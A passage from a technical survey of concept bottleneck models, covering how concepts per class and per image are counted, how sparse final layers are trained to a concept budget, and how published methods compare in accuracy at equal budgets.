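Adding the same constant to a concept's logit for every image leaves NEC unchanged but can change NCC. Suppose concept 5's logits average 10 before centring, so its uncentred value for this image is 11 instead of 1. The final layer can keep its weights and compensate by subtracting 1 from class A's score and 0.5 from class C's, which leaves every class score the same as before for every image.

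However, the contributions are different, with concept 5 now adding 1.1 to class A and 0.55 to class C. At 95% coverage, class A needs three concepts, class C needs five, and NCC rises from 2.33 to 3. Comparing the NCC of two models therefore makes sense only if both centre their logits the same way.

LF-CBM, VLG-CBM and M-CBM all centre logits on the training average. Srivastava and colleagues take a negative logit to mean that the concept is absent, and their explanations label it "NOT" followed by the concept's name. This is only approximately right, because an image can show a concept and still score slightly below average on it.

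For an idealised yes-or-no concept, centring makes absence count for more when the concept is common, which is sensible. If the concept appears in 1% of images, its rescaled value is 9.95 when present and −0.10 when absent, so its absence adds little to a score. If it appears in 90% of images, the values are 0.33 and −3, so its absence can add a lot.

Models differ in how much they rely on absent concepts. Srivastava and colleagues took the top five contributions for each CUB test image, 28,950 in all, and counted those with negative logits. They found 162 (0.56%) for VLG-CBM and 6,687 (23.10%) for LF-CBM. NCC counts present and absent concepts equally, although a reader learns less about a bird from "NOT long, blue-gray wings" than from a feature it has.

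Different weights can also produce the same predictions but different counts. Adding 20 to concept 1's weight for every class raises all three scores by 40. The differences between the scores don't change, so the predicted probabilities stay the same. But concept 1 now accounts for more than 95% of every class score, so NCC falls to 1, while NEC rises to 3.33 because class B now has a nonzero weight for concept 1. A penalty on weights discourages this, since the added weight increases the penalty without improving the predictions.

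### M-CBM under both counts

De Santis and colleagues trained M-CBM to both budgets on CUB, ImageNet and ISIC2018, a dataset of close-up images of pigmented skin lesions in seven categories. The last column gives the largest vocabulary that NEC = 5 would allow if the model had unlimited concepts.

| Dataset | Accuracy, NEC = 5 (%) | Accuracy, NCC = 5 (%) | Used vocabulary, NEC = 5 | Used vocabulary, NCC = 5 | K | Cap at NEC = 5 |
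|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 72.54 | 73.70 | 253 | 271 | 278 | 1,000 |
| ISIC2018 | 69.38 | 72.75 | 29 | 47 | 73 | 35 |
| ImageNet | 71.23 | 72.18 | 2,343 | 2,572 | 2,648 | 5,000 |

Accuracy and used vocabulary are higher under NCC on all three datasets. On CUB and ImageNet, the gains of about one point come from NCC = 5 being a looser budget. The cap can't be the reason on these two, because it is well above the number of concepts the model has.

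ISIC2018 is the case De Santis and colleagues had in mind. With seven classes, NEC = 5 allows only 35 nonzero weights. M-CBM spread them over 29 concepts, so at least 23 of those concepts had a nonzero weight for only one class. Under NCC = 5, M-CBM used 47 concepts, so its NEC was at least 47/7, or about 6.7. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points, about three times the gain on the other two datasets.

This result supports the argument that NEC is too strict when there are few classes, but it comes from only one dataset. Balanced accuracy, which gives each lesion category equal weight, rose by just 1.2 points, from 68.97% to 70.14%. The extra concepts may have helped mainly with the most common lesions. That would fit the argument about varied classes if common lesions vary more in appearance, which these figures don't establish.

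The accuracy gap between the two counts narrows at larger budgets. Averaged over the six budgets from 5 to 30, accuracy under NCC is higher by 0.5 points on CUB, 2.0 on ISIC2018 and 0.6 on ImageNet. But a gap of one to three points matters when comparing methods, so one model's result at NCC = 5 isn't directly comparable to another's at NEC = 5.

### Concepts that affect any class

Even when NEC is low, a very large number of concepts can affect the scores for a single image, because different classes can use different concepts. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) pointed this out in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* and proposed counting concepts per image across all classes. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) formally defines this count as the number of concepts that have a nonzero score on the image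 and a nonzero weight for at least one class.

If scores are never exactly zero, this count is the same for every image and equals the used vocabulary. It becomes a different measure when a model sets some scores to zero. UCBM, the model in both papers, does this with a selector that runs before the final layer. The version below keeps only a fixed number of concepts with the highest scores for each image. The table gives the average number that affect any class, with K in brackets:

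| Model | ImageNet | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LF-CBM | 4,238 (4,521) | 212 (212) | 1,820 (2,008) |
| VLG-CBM, NEC = 5 | 3,019 (4,300) | 662 (671) | 1,383 (2,186) |
| UCBM without selection | 3,000 (3,000) | 200 (200) | 1,825 (1,825) |
| UCBM with selection | 42 (3,000) | 64 (200) | 162 (1,825) |

VLG-CBM uses an average of five concepts per class on ImageNet, but about 3,019 concepts affect the scores for a typical image. The second count is larger because it covers all 1,000 classes, which together have 5,000 weights spread over those concepts.

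Schrodi and colleagues argue that such a large number of concepts makes a classification hard to understand, since even a concept that isn't visible in the image can affect the result through another class. This is true when all the class scores are considered, but most classes score far below the top one, and a user has little reason to examine them.

Their 2025 paper also reports a count much closer to what a user would read. For each image, they found the smallest number of concepts that cover 95% of the absolute contributions to the predicted class. This is the predicted-class version of NCC, published ten months before De Santis and colleagues introduced the name. The results for UCBM are:

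| Dataset | Without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| CUB | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| Places365 | 46.1 | 24.7 |

On ImageNet, selection cut the number of concepts affecting any class from 3,000 to 42, but the number affecting the predicted class fell only from 8.8 to 5.0. On CUB, the number affecting any class fell by two thirds, while the number affecting the predicted class hardly changed. Evidently, most of the removed concepts had contributed little to the predicted class's score.

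(These figures are not directly comparable with M-CBM's NCC. UCBM's scores are cosine similarities, and its selector subtracts a learned threshold from each one, so zero has a different meaning.)

Individual classes again differ widely from the averages. Schrodi and colleagues found that UCBM typically needs only one concept to cover 95% of the score for classes such as goldfish, jigsaw puzzle and umbrella, but about 13 for golden retrievers, Tibetan terriers and monasteries. Distinguishing similar dog breeds plausibly takes more evidence than recognising a jigsaw puzzle, so forcing every class down to the same number of concepts would make little sense.

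A model can use few concepts per image and still use many overall. UCBM uses 42 concepts for each ImageNet photograph, but it can choose a different 42 from its list of 3,000 each time. Someone checking that every concept means what it appears to mean still has to examine all the concepts the model uses across all images.

### Counting only positive evidence

Some counts leave out contributions that lower a class score. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses such a count for a network that, unlike the standard concept bottleneck model, has sparse autoencoders at intermediate layers and can have several more layers between the concepts and the prediction. The same counting methods still apply because the network is designed so that each class score can be split exactly into concept contributions.

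For each image, they report how many concepts are active and how many of the largest are needed to cover 80% of the positive contributions to a class score. The second number is much smaller because, as they point out, the active concepts serve all the classes, and explaining a single class takes fewer. The network also needs more active concepts to reach the same accuracy when the autoencoder sits at an earlier layer.

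Some of those active concepts do little to distinguish one image from another. At one of the earlier layers, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found a small set of concepts that contributed to every decision, and deleting a few of them sharply reduced accuracy. Including such concepts adds the same amount to every image's count but does little to explain why two images got different labels.

In the worked example, class A has only positive contributions, and covering 80% of them takes two concepts. For class C, the positive contributions are 1, 0.5, 0.16 and 0.05, so two concepts are again enough. The count leaves out concept 6, whose contribution of −0.6 is the second largest in size. Class B has no positive contributions, so its count is zero. Counting positive evidence suits a reader who wants to know what supports a prediction, but it can miss the main reason the model did not predict another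 class.

### A count without a cut-off

NCC is a whole number for each image and class, and it depends on the chosen coverage level. A measure based on entropy, which describes how evenly a total is divided, can avoid both limitations. Let p_k be concept k's share of the absolute contributions to a class. The entropy is H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k, and its exponential, e^H, can be read as an effective number of concepts. It equals n when n concepts contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, so it is 1 when a single concept contributes everything. Ecologists use the same formula to calculate an effective number of species.

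For class A, the shares are 4/5.1, 1/5.1 and 0.1/5.1, or about 78%, 20% and 2%. The entropy of these shares is 0.587, and e^0.587 is about 1.8. The same calculation gives 1 for class B and 3.7 for class C.

This entropy-based count reflects differences that NCC does not. Suppose one class has shares of 50%, 46% and 4%, while another has 90%, 6% and 4%. Both need two concepts for 95% coverage, but their entropy-based counts are 2.3 and 1.5. The second count is lower because that class depends much more heavily on a single concept.

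The entropy-based count can understate how many concepts make small contributions. If one concept supplies 60% of a score and 1,000 others supply 0.04% each, the count is about 31, but covering 95% of the score takes 876 concepts. Someone who read the top 31 would see only about 61% of the score, so the entropy-based count is a poor basis for deciding how many concepts to show. It is better suited to measuring how much a score depends on its largest contributions.

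(Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also report an entropy, but it measures how widely a concept's activations spread across classes. It is zero for a concept that is active only on one class, however many concepts that class uses.)

### How many concepts an image needs

All these counts describe how a finished model distributes its weights or contributions. They don't measure how few concepts would be enough to get the right answer. In the worked example, using only concept 1 would give A, B and C scores of 4, 0 and 1, so the model would still predict A, even though NCC for class A is 2 and the class has three nonzero weights.

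*AnyBottle* (2026) describes a separate strand of research on how many concepts a given input needs and whether one model can work at several budgets without retraining. Its model's final layer can predict from the first few concepts in an ordered list, wherever the list is cut, so the user can choose the budget after training.

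## Training a model to a fixed concept budget

A more common approach is to fix the budget during training, by fitting the final layer until the chosen count reaches its target. For sparse layers the usual procedure is the one Srivastava and colleagues used to bring VLG-CBM and LF-CBM to NEC = 5:

1. Train the concept bottleneck layer, then freeze it.
2. Compute the concept logits of every training image and rescale each concept to mean zero and unit variance.
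3. Fit the final layer at many strengths of a penalty on its weights.
4. Take the fit whose NEC is closest to the target.
5. Set the smallest remaining weights to zero until NEC is exact.

Freezing the concept layer keeps the concept scores fixed while the budget tightens. Otherwise, training could pack class information into the few remaining concepts. The concept logits have to be rescaled because the penalty depends on the size of the weights. Without rescaling, a concept with logits in the thousands would need only a tiny weight and would incur little penalty. Logits for test images have to be rescaled with the mean and variance of the training images' logits.

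### The elastic-net penalty

The final layer minimises

(1/N) Σ_i CE(W_F g(z_i) + b_F, y_i) + λ [ (1 − α) ½‖W_F‖² + α‖W_F‖₁ ]

CE is the cross-entropy, which is the negative log of the probability the model gives to the correct class y_i. The part in square brackets is the elastic-net penalty, where ‖W_F‖² is the sum of the squared weights and ‖W_F‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. λ controls the strength of the penalty, and α controls the mix of the two terms.

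The absolute-value term pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight already is, so a concept that improves the predictions too little gets a weight of exactly zero. The squared term's pull fades as a weight shrinks, so on its own it would leave many small weights. It also makes the solution unique and shares weight among correlated concepts, which then tend to become nonzero together. This is a drawback under a small budget, since "long beak" and "long pointed bill" may take two of a class's five places. De Santis and colleagues set α to 0.99, which makes the penalty almost entirely the absolute-value term.

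### The GLM-SAGA solver

The usual solver is GLM-SAGA. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) introduced it to put sparse final layers on ordinary networks. Each update first moves the weights in the direction that reduces the cross-entropy, with step size γ. It then moves each weight towards zero by γλα, stopping at zero if the weight would cross it, and divides the result by 1 + γλ(1 − α).

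With γ = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.99, the second part subtracts 0.0099 and divides by 1.0001. A weight of 0.05 becomes 0.0401, and a weight of 0.008 becomes exactly zero. This is why GLM-SAGA needs no cut-off to decide which weights count as zero.

GLM-SAGA works on small batches of images, which give noisy estimates of the gradient. It stores the most recent gradient for every image and uses the average of the stored values to correct each batch's estimate. For a linear layer, an image's gradient is its prediction error times its inputs, so the solver only needs to store one error per class for each image. Wong and colleagues fitted 100 penalty strengths on CIFAR-10, with 2,048 features and 50,000 images, in 33 minutes on a GPU. The standard package, glmnet, took nearly 13 hours on a CPU. GLM-SAGA took about six hours to do the same job on ImageNet.

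Stopping training too early can give the wrong count, because weights may still be reaching or leaving zero. Wong and colleagues usually stop when an update changes the weights by less than 0.0001 overall, and they found that the number of nonzero weights had settled by then. On ImageNet, they stop once the training loss has failed to improve by more than 0.0001 for five passes through the data.

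### Following the regularisation path

The fits at different penalty strengths form the **regularisation path**. The first fit uses λ_max, the weakest penalty that keeps every weight at zero, and each later fit uses a weaker one. Each later fit also starts from the previous solution, which saves time because neighbouring solutions are similar. Srivastava and colleagues use 50 strengths spaced evenly on a log scale from λ_max to λ_max/500, so each is about 12% weaker than the one before. Wong and colleagues default to 100 strengths down to λ_max/1000, in steps of about 7%.

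A short calculation gives λ_max and the first weight to become nonzero as λ decreases. When all weights are zero, the model predicts each class r with probability π_r, its share of the training images. Let m_{r,k} be the average rescaled logit of concept k on images of class r. Moving the weight that connects concept k to class r away from zero reduces the cross-entropy at a rate of π_r|m_{r,k}| and increases the penalty at a rate of λα. The first weight to become nonzero is therefore the one with the largest π_r|m_{r,k}|, and λ_max is that value divided by α.

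The factor π_r gives common classes an advantage. A concept that separates a class making up 50% of the images gets a weight much earlier than an equally distinctive concept for a class making up 1%. This probably helps explain why M-CBM's skin-lesion model has a richer set of concepts for ordinary moles than for dermatofibroma, a rare category. De Santis and colleagues also suggest class imbalance as the reason.

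### Reaching the exact count

For the 200 bird species in CUB, an NEC of 5 means 1,000 nonzero weights. If the closest fit on the path has 1,040, its NEC is 5.2, and deleting the 40 smallest nonzero weights brings it to exactly 5. Deletion can only lower the count, so the starting fit must be at or above the target.

To reach a target NCC, De Santis and colleagues keep the same penalty and solver, compute NCC at 95% coverage after each fit, and tune λ until NCC is close to the target. They do not prune weights to reach an exact value, and pruning small weights would work poorly. In the six-concept example of the previous section, deleting both weights of concept 5 lowers NEC from 3 to 2.33 but leaves NCC at 2.33, because those contributions were already outside the 95%. Trying more penalty strengths between two neighbouring fits works better, since NCC is an average over many images and classes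 and can change in very small steps.

NEC depends only on the weights, but NCC also depends on the images used to compute it, so a model tuned to NCC = 5 on training images may have a slightly different NCC on test images.

### Adapting the network to the sparse layer

The procedure so far never changes the backbone. In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) tested how much accuracy a model recovers when the backbone can adapt. They used GLM-SAGA to choose a final layer that uses at most five features per class on average, a measure later called NEC. They chose five because it is the low end of a well-known psychological estimate that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two. They then froze the sparse layer and trained the rest of the network.

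On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with a dense final layer had an accuracy of 76.1%. The sparse layer cut this to 62.2%, and retraining the network raised it to 76.7%. When all 1,000 classes had to share 50 features, retraining raised accuracy from 44.8% to 72.8%. But the same retraining lowered DenseNet121's accuracy on a large bird dataset from 72.8% to 64.6%.

The features in *Take 5* have no names that retraining could make inaccurate. In a concept bottleneck model, retraining the backbone to predict classes would let the concept scores stop matching the concepts they are named after, as in joint training. *Take 5* shows that retraining can recover much of the accuracy lost at a small budget, but it doesn't show that concept scores would still match their names afterwards.

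### A dense layer on very few concepts

LM4CV reaches a budget by shortening the concept list. Its final layer is dense, so at NEC = 5 every class has to use the same five concepts. With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, LM4CV scored only 3.63% on CUB at NEC = 5. A sparse layer over 512 random directions scored 25.37% at the same NEC, because each species could use a different set of five. LM4CV's low score reflects the sharing of five concepts among 200 species more than the quality of its phrases.

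(LaBo has no method of its own for reaching a given NEC, so Srivastava and colleagues trained a sparse final layer on its concept scores.)

### Sparsemax with a learned temperature

Du, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model*, designed a model, FCBM, whose concept list can change after training. A second network takes the CLIP vector of each concept's name and outputs that concept's weight for every class. New concepts therefore get weights without retraining, but replacing the whole list with one written by DeepSeek-V3 cut ImageNet accuracy from 66.3% to 29.2% with a ResNet-50 backbone, before any fine-tuning.

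The generated weights are dense, so FCBM passes them through sparsemax, a relative of softmax that can output exact zeros. For each class, sparsemax subtracts a threshold ξ from all the weights and sets any negative results to zero. It chooses ξ so that the remaining weights add up to a fixed total τ, called the temperature. If a class has raw weights of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, the results are:

| Temperature τ | Threshold ξ | Final weights | Concepts kept |
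|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.10, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.25, 0.05, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.57, 0.37, 0.07, 0 | 3 |

A higher temperature therefore keeps more concepts. Du and colleagues describe the opposite, but their algorithm matches the table, as does their training schedule, which lowers the temperature to make the layer sparser. The schedule stops once NEC falls below 30, after which the temperature is learned along with the other parameters.

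Sparsemax directly fixes the total weight per class. The number of concepts depends on how that total is divided, so NEC only approximates the target. FCBM's NEC ranged from 23.2 to 29.7 across five datasets and two backbones. The final weights are never negative, so a concept can count against a class only when its score is negative.

Du and colleagues also tried replacing sparsemax with a rule that keeps only the 30 strongest concepts. With a large CLIP backbone, this made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 (97.3% against 97.2% with sparsemax) but was much worse on CIFAR-100 (65.2% against 83.6%).

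### Nested heads over an ordered list

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, train one model that works at several budgets. They first rank the concepts, starting with the one that is most informative about the class. Each later choice maximises

I(c; y) − average of I(c; c′) over the concepts c′ already chosen

where I is mutual information. The subtraction penalises repetition, so after "red breast" the ranking favours a beak shape over "red chest".

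The model then has several dense final layers, or heads. One uses the first 8 concepts, another the first 16, and so on up to the full list, and all of them train together with the backbone. A cheaper version uses one set of weights for every budget and simply ignores the concepts beyond the cut, so it can stop at any number. Using CUB's 112 human-labelled attributes, the accuracies (in %) were:

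| Concepts used | Separate heads | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40.94 | 38.30 |
| 16 | 63.24 | 61.70 |
| 32 | 71.80 | 71.30 |
| 64 | 73.21 | 72.68 |
| 112 | 73.20 | 72.94 |

The model reaches most of its accuracy with the first 32 concepts. Serving several budgets at once lowers accuracy slightly, as an ordinary model trained jointly on only the first 16 concepts did a little better, at 65.84%. The order of the concepts matters a great deal for the smallest heads. With eight concepts, the F1 score, averaged over the species, was about 34% with the ranking and about 3% with a random order.

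Because the heads are dense, the 16-concept head's NEC and total vocabulary are both 16. A sparse model at NEC = 5 uses fewer concepts per species but many more overall (662 for VLG-CBM in the earlier comparison). The nested design does not make the explanation of a single class especially short, but it suits someone who corrects concept scores by hand, because the same short list applies to every photograph.

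Training the heads together with the backbone can also cause leakage. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a sequential version, finishing the concept layer before starting the heads. With 16 concepts it reached 72.09%, almost nine points above the joint version, and with 112 it reached 73.75%. The nine-point gap is surprising because joint training was the most accurate option for Koh and colleagues on birds. Sequential training does not rule out leakage, so Chen and colleagues go too far in describing this version as free of it. Concept scores still leaked in the digit experiment of Mahinpei and colleagues, which also used sequential training.

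### Why showing the top five is no substitute

When Srivastava and colleagues cut CUB models to five weights per class, in the experiment described at the start, between 49% and 98% of predictions changed in the three models trained without a budget. So training without a budget and showing the user only the five most important concepts would be simpler, but those concepts may not be enough to produce the model's prediction. Only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions changed, but this is not a fair comparison of the methods, since that model had little left to prune. Many predictions might also have changed in an unconstrained VLG-CBM, and very few would probably have changed in an LF-CBM trained to NEC = 5.

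Wong and colleagues had run a similar test in 2021 on ordinary, unnamed features, and they also measured what the hidden features could do alone. They kept the ten largest weights per class for images and the five largest for film-review sentiment. The accuracies (in %) were:

| Task | Final layer | All features | Largest weights only | All the others only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Dense | 74.03 | 58.46 | 55.22 |
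| ImageNet | Sparse | 72.24 | 69.78 | 10.84 |
| Review sentiment | Dense | 91.51 | 53.10 | 91.28 |
| Review sentiment | Sparse | 90.37 | 90.37 | 50.92 |
| Ten kinds of scene | Dense | 83.30 | 83.60 | 81.20 |
| Ten kinds of scene | Sparse | 77.40 | 77.40 | 10.00 |

The sentiment result is the most striking, because the dense model's five "most important" features alone did barely better than chance, and the model worked almost perfectly without them. The scene classifier is a partial exception, since its top ten features were enough on their own. But the remaining features were nearly enough too, so its predictions didn't depend exclusively on the top ten.

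Training to a budget also changes which concepts appear. For one bird photograph, LF-CBM's top five concepts contributed about 7.1 to the class score, and all the others contributed 4.22. After training to NEC = 5, the others contributed nothing. "NOT white and black coloration", previously the second-largest contribution, dropped off the list, and "NOT yellowish-brown wings" joined it. With a budget, the explanation includes every concept that contributed to the score, but Srivastava and colleagues point out that some explanations were still wrong or unhelpful at NEC = 5.

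### Practical mistakes

Choosing the penalty using test data is a mistake. A fixed NEC target mostly prevents this, because the fit is chosen by concept count rather than accuracy. The risk returns when accuracy guides the choice, as when Wong and colleagues took the sparsest layer within 5% of the best accuracy. They measured accuracy on held-out validation images, by default 10% of the training data. Srivastava and colleagues also reserve 10%, or 5% for Places365, to tune their other settings. Chen and colleagues reran an earlier model, Sparse CBM, on CUB's official split because the random split used in the original work could let test images influence model selection.

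Another mistake is to prune heavily without refitting, because the remaining weights were fitted alongside the deleted ones. Deleting 40 tiny weights out of 1,040 should do little harm, but the sparse ImageNet layer in the table above lost 2.5 points when its 20 to 30 features per class were cut to ten. If the path jumps from an NEC of 4 to 9, it is better to fit more penalty strengths in between. If heavy pruning is unavoidable, the surviving weights can be retrained with the deleted ones held at zero, as long as every model in the comparison gets the same treatment.

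Reporting the target NEC instead of the value reached is also a mistake. Du and colleagues aimed for an NEC of about 30 in all their sparse models, but the actual values ranged from 23.2 to 34.3. Their appendix lists every value, but their main table gives only each method's average over five datasets. FCBM's average with the large CLIP backbone is 28.1, for example, although its value on CIFAR-10 is 23.2. Such differences may matter little at a budget of 30, but at a budget of five, accuracy can change quickly with each extra concept, so an error of the same proportion could decide which model looks better.

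## Comparing models at the same budget

LaBo, PCBM and random phrases reached almost the same ImageNet accuracy in Wang and Paschke's tests, which set no concept budget. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues compared models at NEC = 5 and found ImageNet accuracies ranging from 4% to 60%.

They report two figures for each model. **ANEC-5** is accuracy at NEC = 5, and **ANEC-avg** is mean accuracy over NEC = 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP as the backbone, the results (in %, ANEC-5 first) were:

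| Concept layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 67.55 / 77.45 | 29.52 / 47.21 | 25.37 / 40.13 | 18.04 / 39.63 |
| LM4CV | 53.72 / 69.02 | 14.64 / 36.70 | 3.63 / 15.25 | 3.77 / 26.65 |
| LaBo | 78.69 / 82.05 | 44.82 / 55.18 | 41.97 / 59.27 | 24.27 / 45.53 |
| LF-CBM | 84.05 / 85.43 | 56.52 / 62.24 | 31.35 / 52.70 | 52.88 / 62.24 |
| VLG-CBM | 88.55 / 88.63 | 65.73 / 66.48 | 60.38 / 66.03 | 59.74 / 62.70 |

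VLG-CBM has the highest ANEC-5 on all four datasets, leading by 4.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 18.4 on CUB. Some of that lead probably comes from how it labels its training images, which the next section covers. The ranking of the other methods depends on the dataset. For example, LF-CBM beats LaBo by 29 points on ImageNet but trails it by 11 on CUB.

The random row helps show how much of a score comes from the concepts themselves. LF-CBM's 31% on CUB and LaBo's 24% on ImageNet are each only six points above the score for random directions.

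The ranking can also change with the size of the budget. On ImageNet, VLG-CBM leads LF-CBM by about seven points at NEC = 5 but by only half a point on average. Taking NEC = 5 out of the averages leaves LF-CBM at about 64.1% over the other five budgets and VLG-CBM at 63.3%, so LF-CBM was probably ahead at some of the larger budgets. (LF-CBM has the same average, 62.24%, on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. That could be a coincidence or a copying error.)

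LaBo and LM4CV only work with CLIP, so the tests on other backbones compare fewer methods:

| Concept layer | CUB, ResNet-18 trained on CUB | ImageNet, ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 68.91 / 73.44 | 41.49 / 61.97 |
| LF-CBM | 53.51 / 69.11 | 60.30 / 67.92 |
| VLG-CBM | 75.79 / 75.82 | 73.15 / 73.98 |

On Places365, with a ResNet-50 backbone, VLG-CBM reached about 42% accuracy at NEC = 5. LF-CBM was about four points behind, and random directions scored 17.57%.

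Srivastava and colleagues give no error bars for these figures because repeating the experiments was too expensive. Gaps of a point or less are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

### Five concepts per species or five in total

LM4CV scores 3.63% on CUB, against 25.37% for random directions, probably because all its classes share the same five concepts. Both models have 1,000 nonzero weights, but a sparse layer over 512 random directions can use a different set of five for each species, out of about 288 billion possible sets.

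LM4CV generally falls further behind the random layer as the number of classes grows, as expected if sharing is the cause. Its accuracy is 80% of the random layer's with ten classes, 50% with 100, 14% with 200 and 21% with 1,000.

The ranking reverses when both models use a dense layer. In Yan and colleagues' test with four concepts, which used a different version of CLIP, GPT-3's list easily beat random words on CUB.

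Srivastava and colleagues blame LM4CV's result on its dense layer, which ties every class to every concept, including irrelevant ones. This is a reasonable criticism of the design, but the test can't show whether LM4CV's phrases are any good, because the phrases and the layer changed together. Putting a sparse layer on a longer list of LM4CV phrases would separate their effects. Srivastava and colleagues did this for LaBo but kept LM4CV's dense design.

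Whether comparing models at equal NEC is fair depends on what the budget is for. At NEC = 5, a person reading the explanation of one class score sees about five concepts in either model, but a person checking whether every concept means what its name says has five to check in the dense model and perhaps hundreds in the sparse one. M-CBM, for example, uses 253 concepts on CUB at this NEC.

The two models also differ in how much they can leak. The dense model's final layer receives five numbers about each photograph, however many classes there are. The sparse model's final layer can receive hundreds, and by the reasoning behind Theorem 4.1, hundreds of arbitrary scores can preserve much of the original feature vector. The same NEC therefore limits leakage much more tightly in a dense model. A comparison of dense and sparse layers should also match the used vocabulary, or at least report it.

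### Random directions that beat LF-CBM

The most awkward result in the 2024 tables is on CUB with the ResNet-18 backbone, where random directions scored 68.91% at NEC = 5. That is more than 15 points above LF-CBM and less than eight below the original network's 76.70%. With a CLIP backbone, random directions scored only 25.37% on the same dataset.

Srivastava and colleagues do not explain this. Two features of the setup probably do, although their experiments test neither directly.

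One explanation is that the backbone had already learned to tell these 200 species apart. Training a network to classify birds moves photographs of the same species closer together in feature space and different species further apart. Photographs of one species then get similar scores along almost any direction, even a random one, so a few scores can narrow down the species considerably. CLIP's training did not require it to separate these species.

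The other results fit this explanation. On ImageNet, random directions reached 30% of VLG-CBM's accuracy with CLIP and 57% with a network trained on ImageNet's classes. On Places365, where the backbone was trained on ImageNet's classes rather than the scene categories, they reached about 42%. On CUB, with the bird-trained network, they reached 91%.

Selection is the other likely factor, because the final layer uses the five most useful of 512 directions for each species. If features vary equally in every direction, as the earlier rough estimate assumed, those five capture about 8% of the squared length of a classifier's weight vector in ResNet-18's 512-dimensional space and about 4% in CLIP's 1,024-dimensional space. Doubling such a small share seems unlikely to raise accuracy from 25% to 69% by itself, so the bird-trained features probably matter more.

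LF-CBM also had fewer concepts to choose from, a little over 200. Many of them describe similar things, such as "a black and white color scheme" and "white and black coloration", so their directions probably overlap. Its low score therefore doesn't prove that its concepts are wrong. Still, an accuracy of 60% or even 68% on this backbone is no evidence that a model's concepts are meaningful. VLG-CBM's 75.79% is far above the 0.5% expected from guessing, but only seven points above random directions.

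### M-CBM and its rivals at NCC = 5

In March 2026, De Santis and colleagues compared M-CBM with three earlier methods at NCC = 5. They replaced VLG-CBM with a class-agnostic version, which looks for every concept in every training image. That takes far more computation, and they left out ImageNet because labelling it would have needed about 300 GPU-days. The table gives accuracy (in %) at NCC = 5, followed by the mean over the six budgets from 5 to 30:

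| Model | CUB | ISIC2018 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DN-CBM, CLIP ResNet-50 | 38.21 / 48.98 | 35.38 / 54.61 | 46.71 / 57.24 |
| DN-CBM, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.12 / 66.19 | 43.92 / 56.08 | 60.23 / 69.98 |
| LF-CBM | 58.08 / 71.09 | 61.44 / 67.55 | 62.20 / 69.08 |
| VLG-CBM, class-agnostic | 69.12 / 72.25 | 64.55 / 72.61 | – |
| M-CBM | 73.70 / 74.18 | 72.75 / 75.51 | 72.18 / 73.64 |
| Original network | 76.67 | 79.37 | 76.15 |

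M-CBM leads in every comparison. At NCC = 5, its margin over the next best model is 4.6 points on CUB, 8.2 on the skin lesions of ISIC2018 and 10.0 on ImageNet. Averaged over all six budgets, the margins are smaller, between two and four points. Three training runs of M-CBM gave nearly identical results, but they all used the same concept labels, so the small spread doesn't include any variation from labelling.

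The comparison with DN-CBM is the least fair, because DN-CBM requires CLIP while the other methods used networks trained on the target dataset. Switching DN-CBM to another version of CLIP raised its accuracy at NCC = 5 by 10 points on CUB and 14 on ImageNet, gains as large as many of the gaps between methods. DN-CBM's low scores may therefore be due to the backbone as much as the concepts.

The methods also get their labels from different sources. M-CBM uses GPT-4.1, for example, and VLG-CBM uses an object detector. De Santis and colleagues reran M-CBM with an open-source model, InternVL3.5, in place of GPT-4.1. Accuracy at NCC = 5 fell to 71.40% on CUB and 67.33% on ISIC2018, but M-CBM still beat its rivals on both datasets. On ImageNet it fell to 56.76%, below LF-CBM and the better DN-CBM. InternVL3.5 gave many units near-identical names, so the ImageNet model had 1,768 concepts after duplicates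 were merged, instead of 2,648. M-CBM's large lead on ImageNet depends on a strong labelling model as well as on finding concepts inside the backbone.

The table has no row for random directions, but the 2024 result gives a rough idea of how they would score on CUB. The two studies used ResNet-18 networks with almost the same accuracy, 76.67% and 76.70%. Random directions scored 68.91% at NEC = 5, and class-agnostic VLG-CBM scored 69.12% at NCC = 5, which is a looser budget. M-CBM scored 72.54% at NEC = 5, less than four points above random directions. These numbers come from separate experiments, so small differences are weak evidence, but the results suggest that class-agnostic VLG-CBM does no better than random directions on this backbone.

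### FCBM near NEC = 30

Du and colleagues compared their flexible model with three others in November 2025, at a target NEC of about 30. One of the rivals, CF-CBM, works from coarse concepts to finer ones. The table gives accuracy (in %) with the actual NEC in brackets:

| Backbone and model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, PCBM | 76.43 (30.7) | 56.24 (31.2) | 58.39 (32.2) | 42.26 (32.2) | 61.38 (34.0) |
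| ResNet-50, LF-CBM | 86.16 (28.2) | 64.62 (24.8) | 56.91 (29.4) | 48.88 (28.2) | 66.03 (26.0) |
| ResNet-50, CF-CBM | 85.42 (26.6) | 64.31 (27.1) | 64.23 (28.6) | 46.39 (29.8) | 65.95 (30.2) |
| ResNet-50, FCBM | 85.59 (27.0) | 64.77 (29.2) | 63.46 (29.4) | 49.13 (29.1) | 66.34 (29.6) |
| ViT-L/14, PCBM | 92.13 (30.2) | 74.29 (30.8) | 68.25 (33.4) | 43.18 (34.3) | 65.79 (34.1) |
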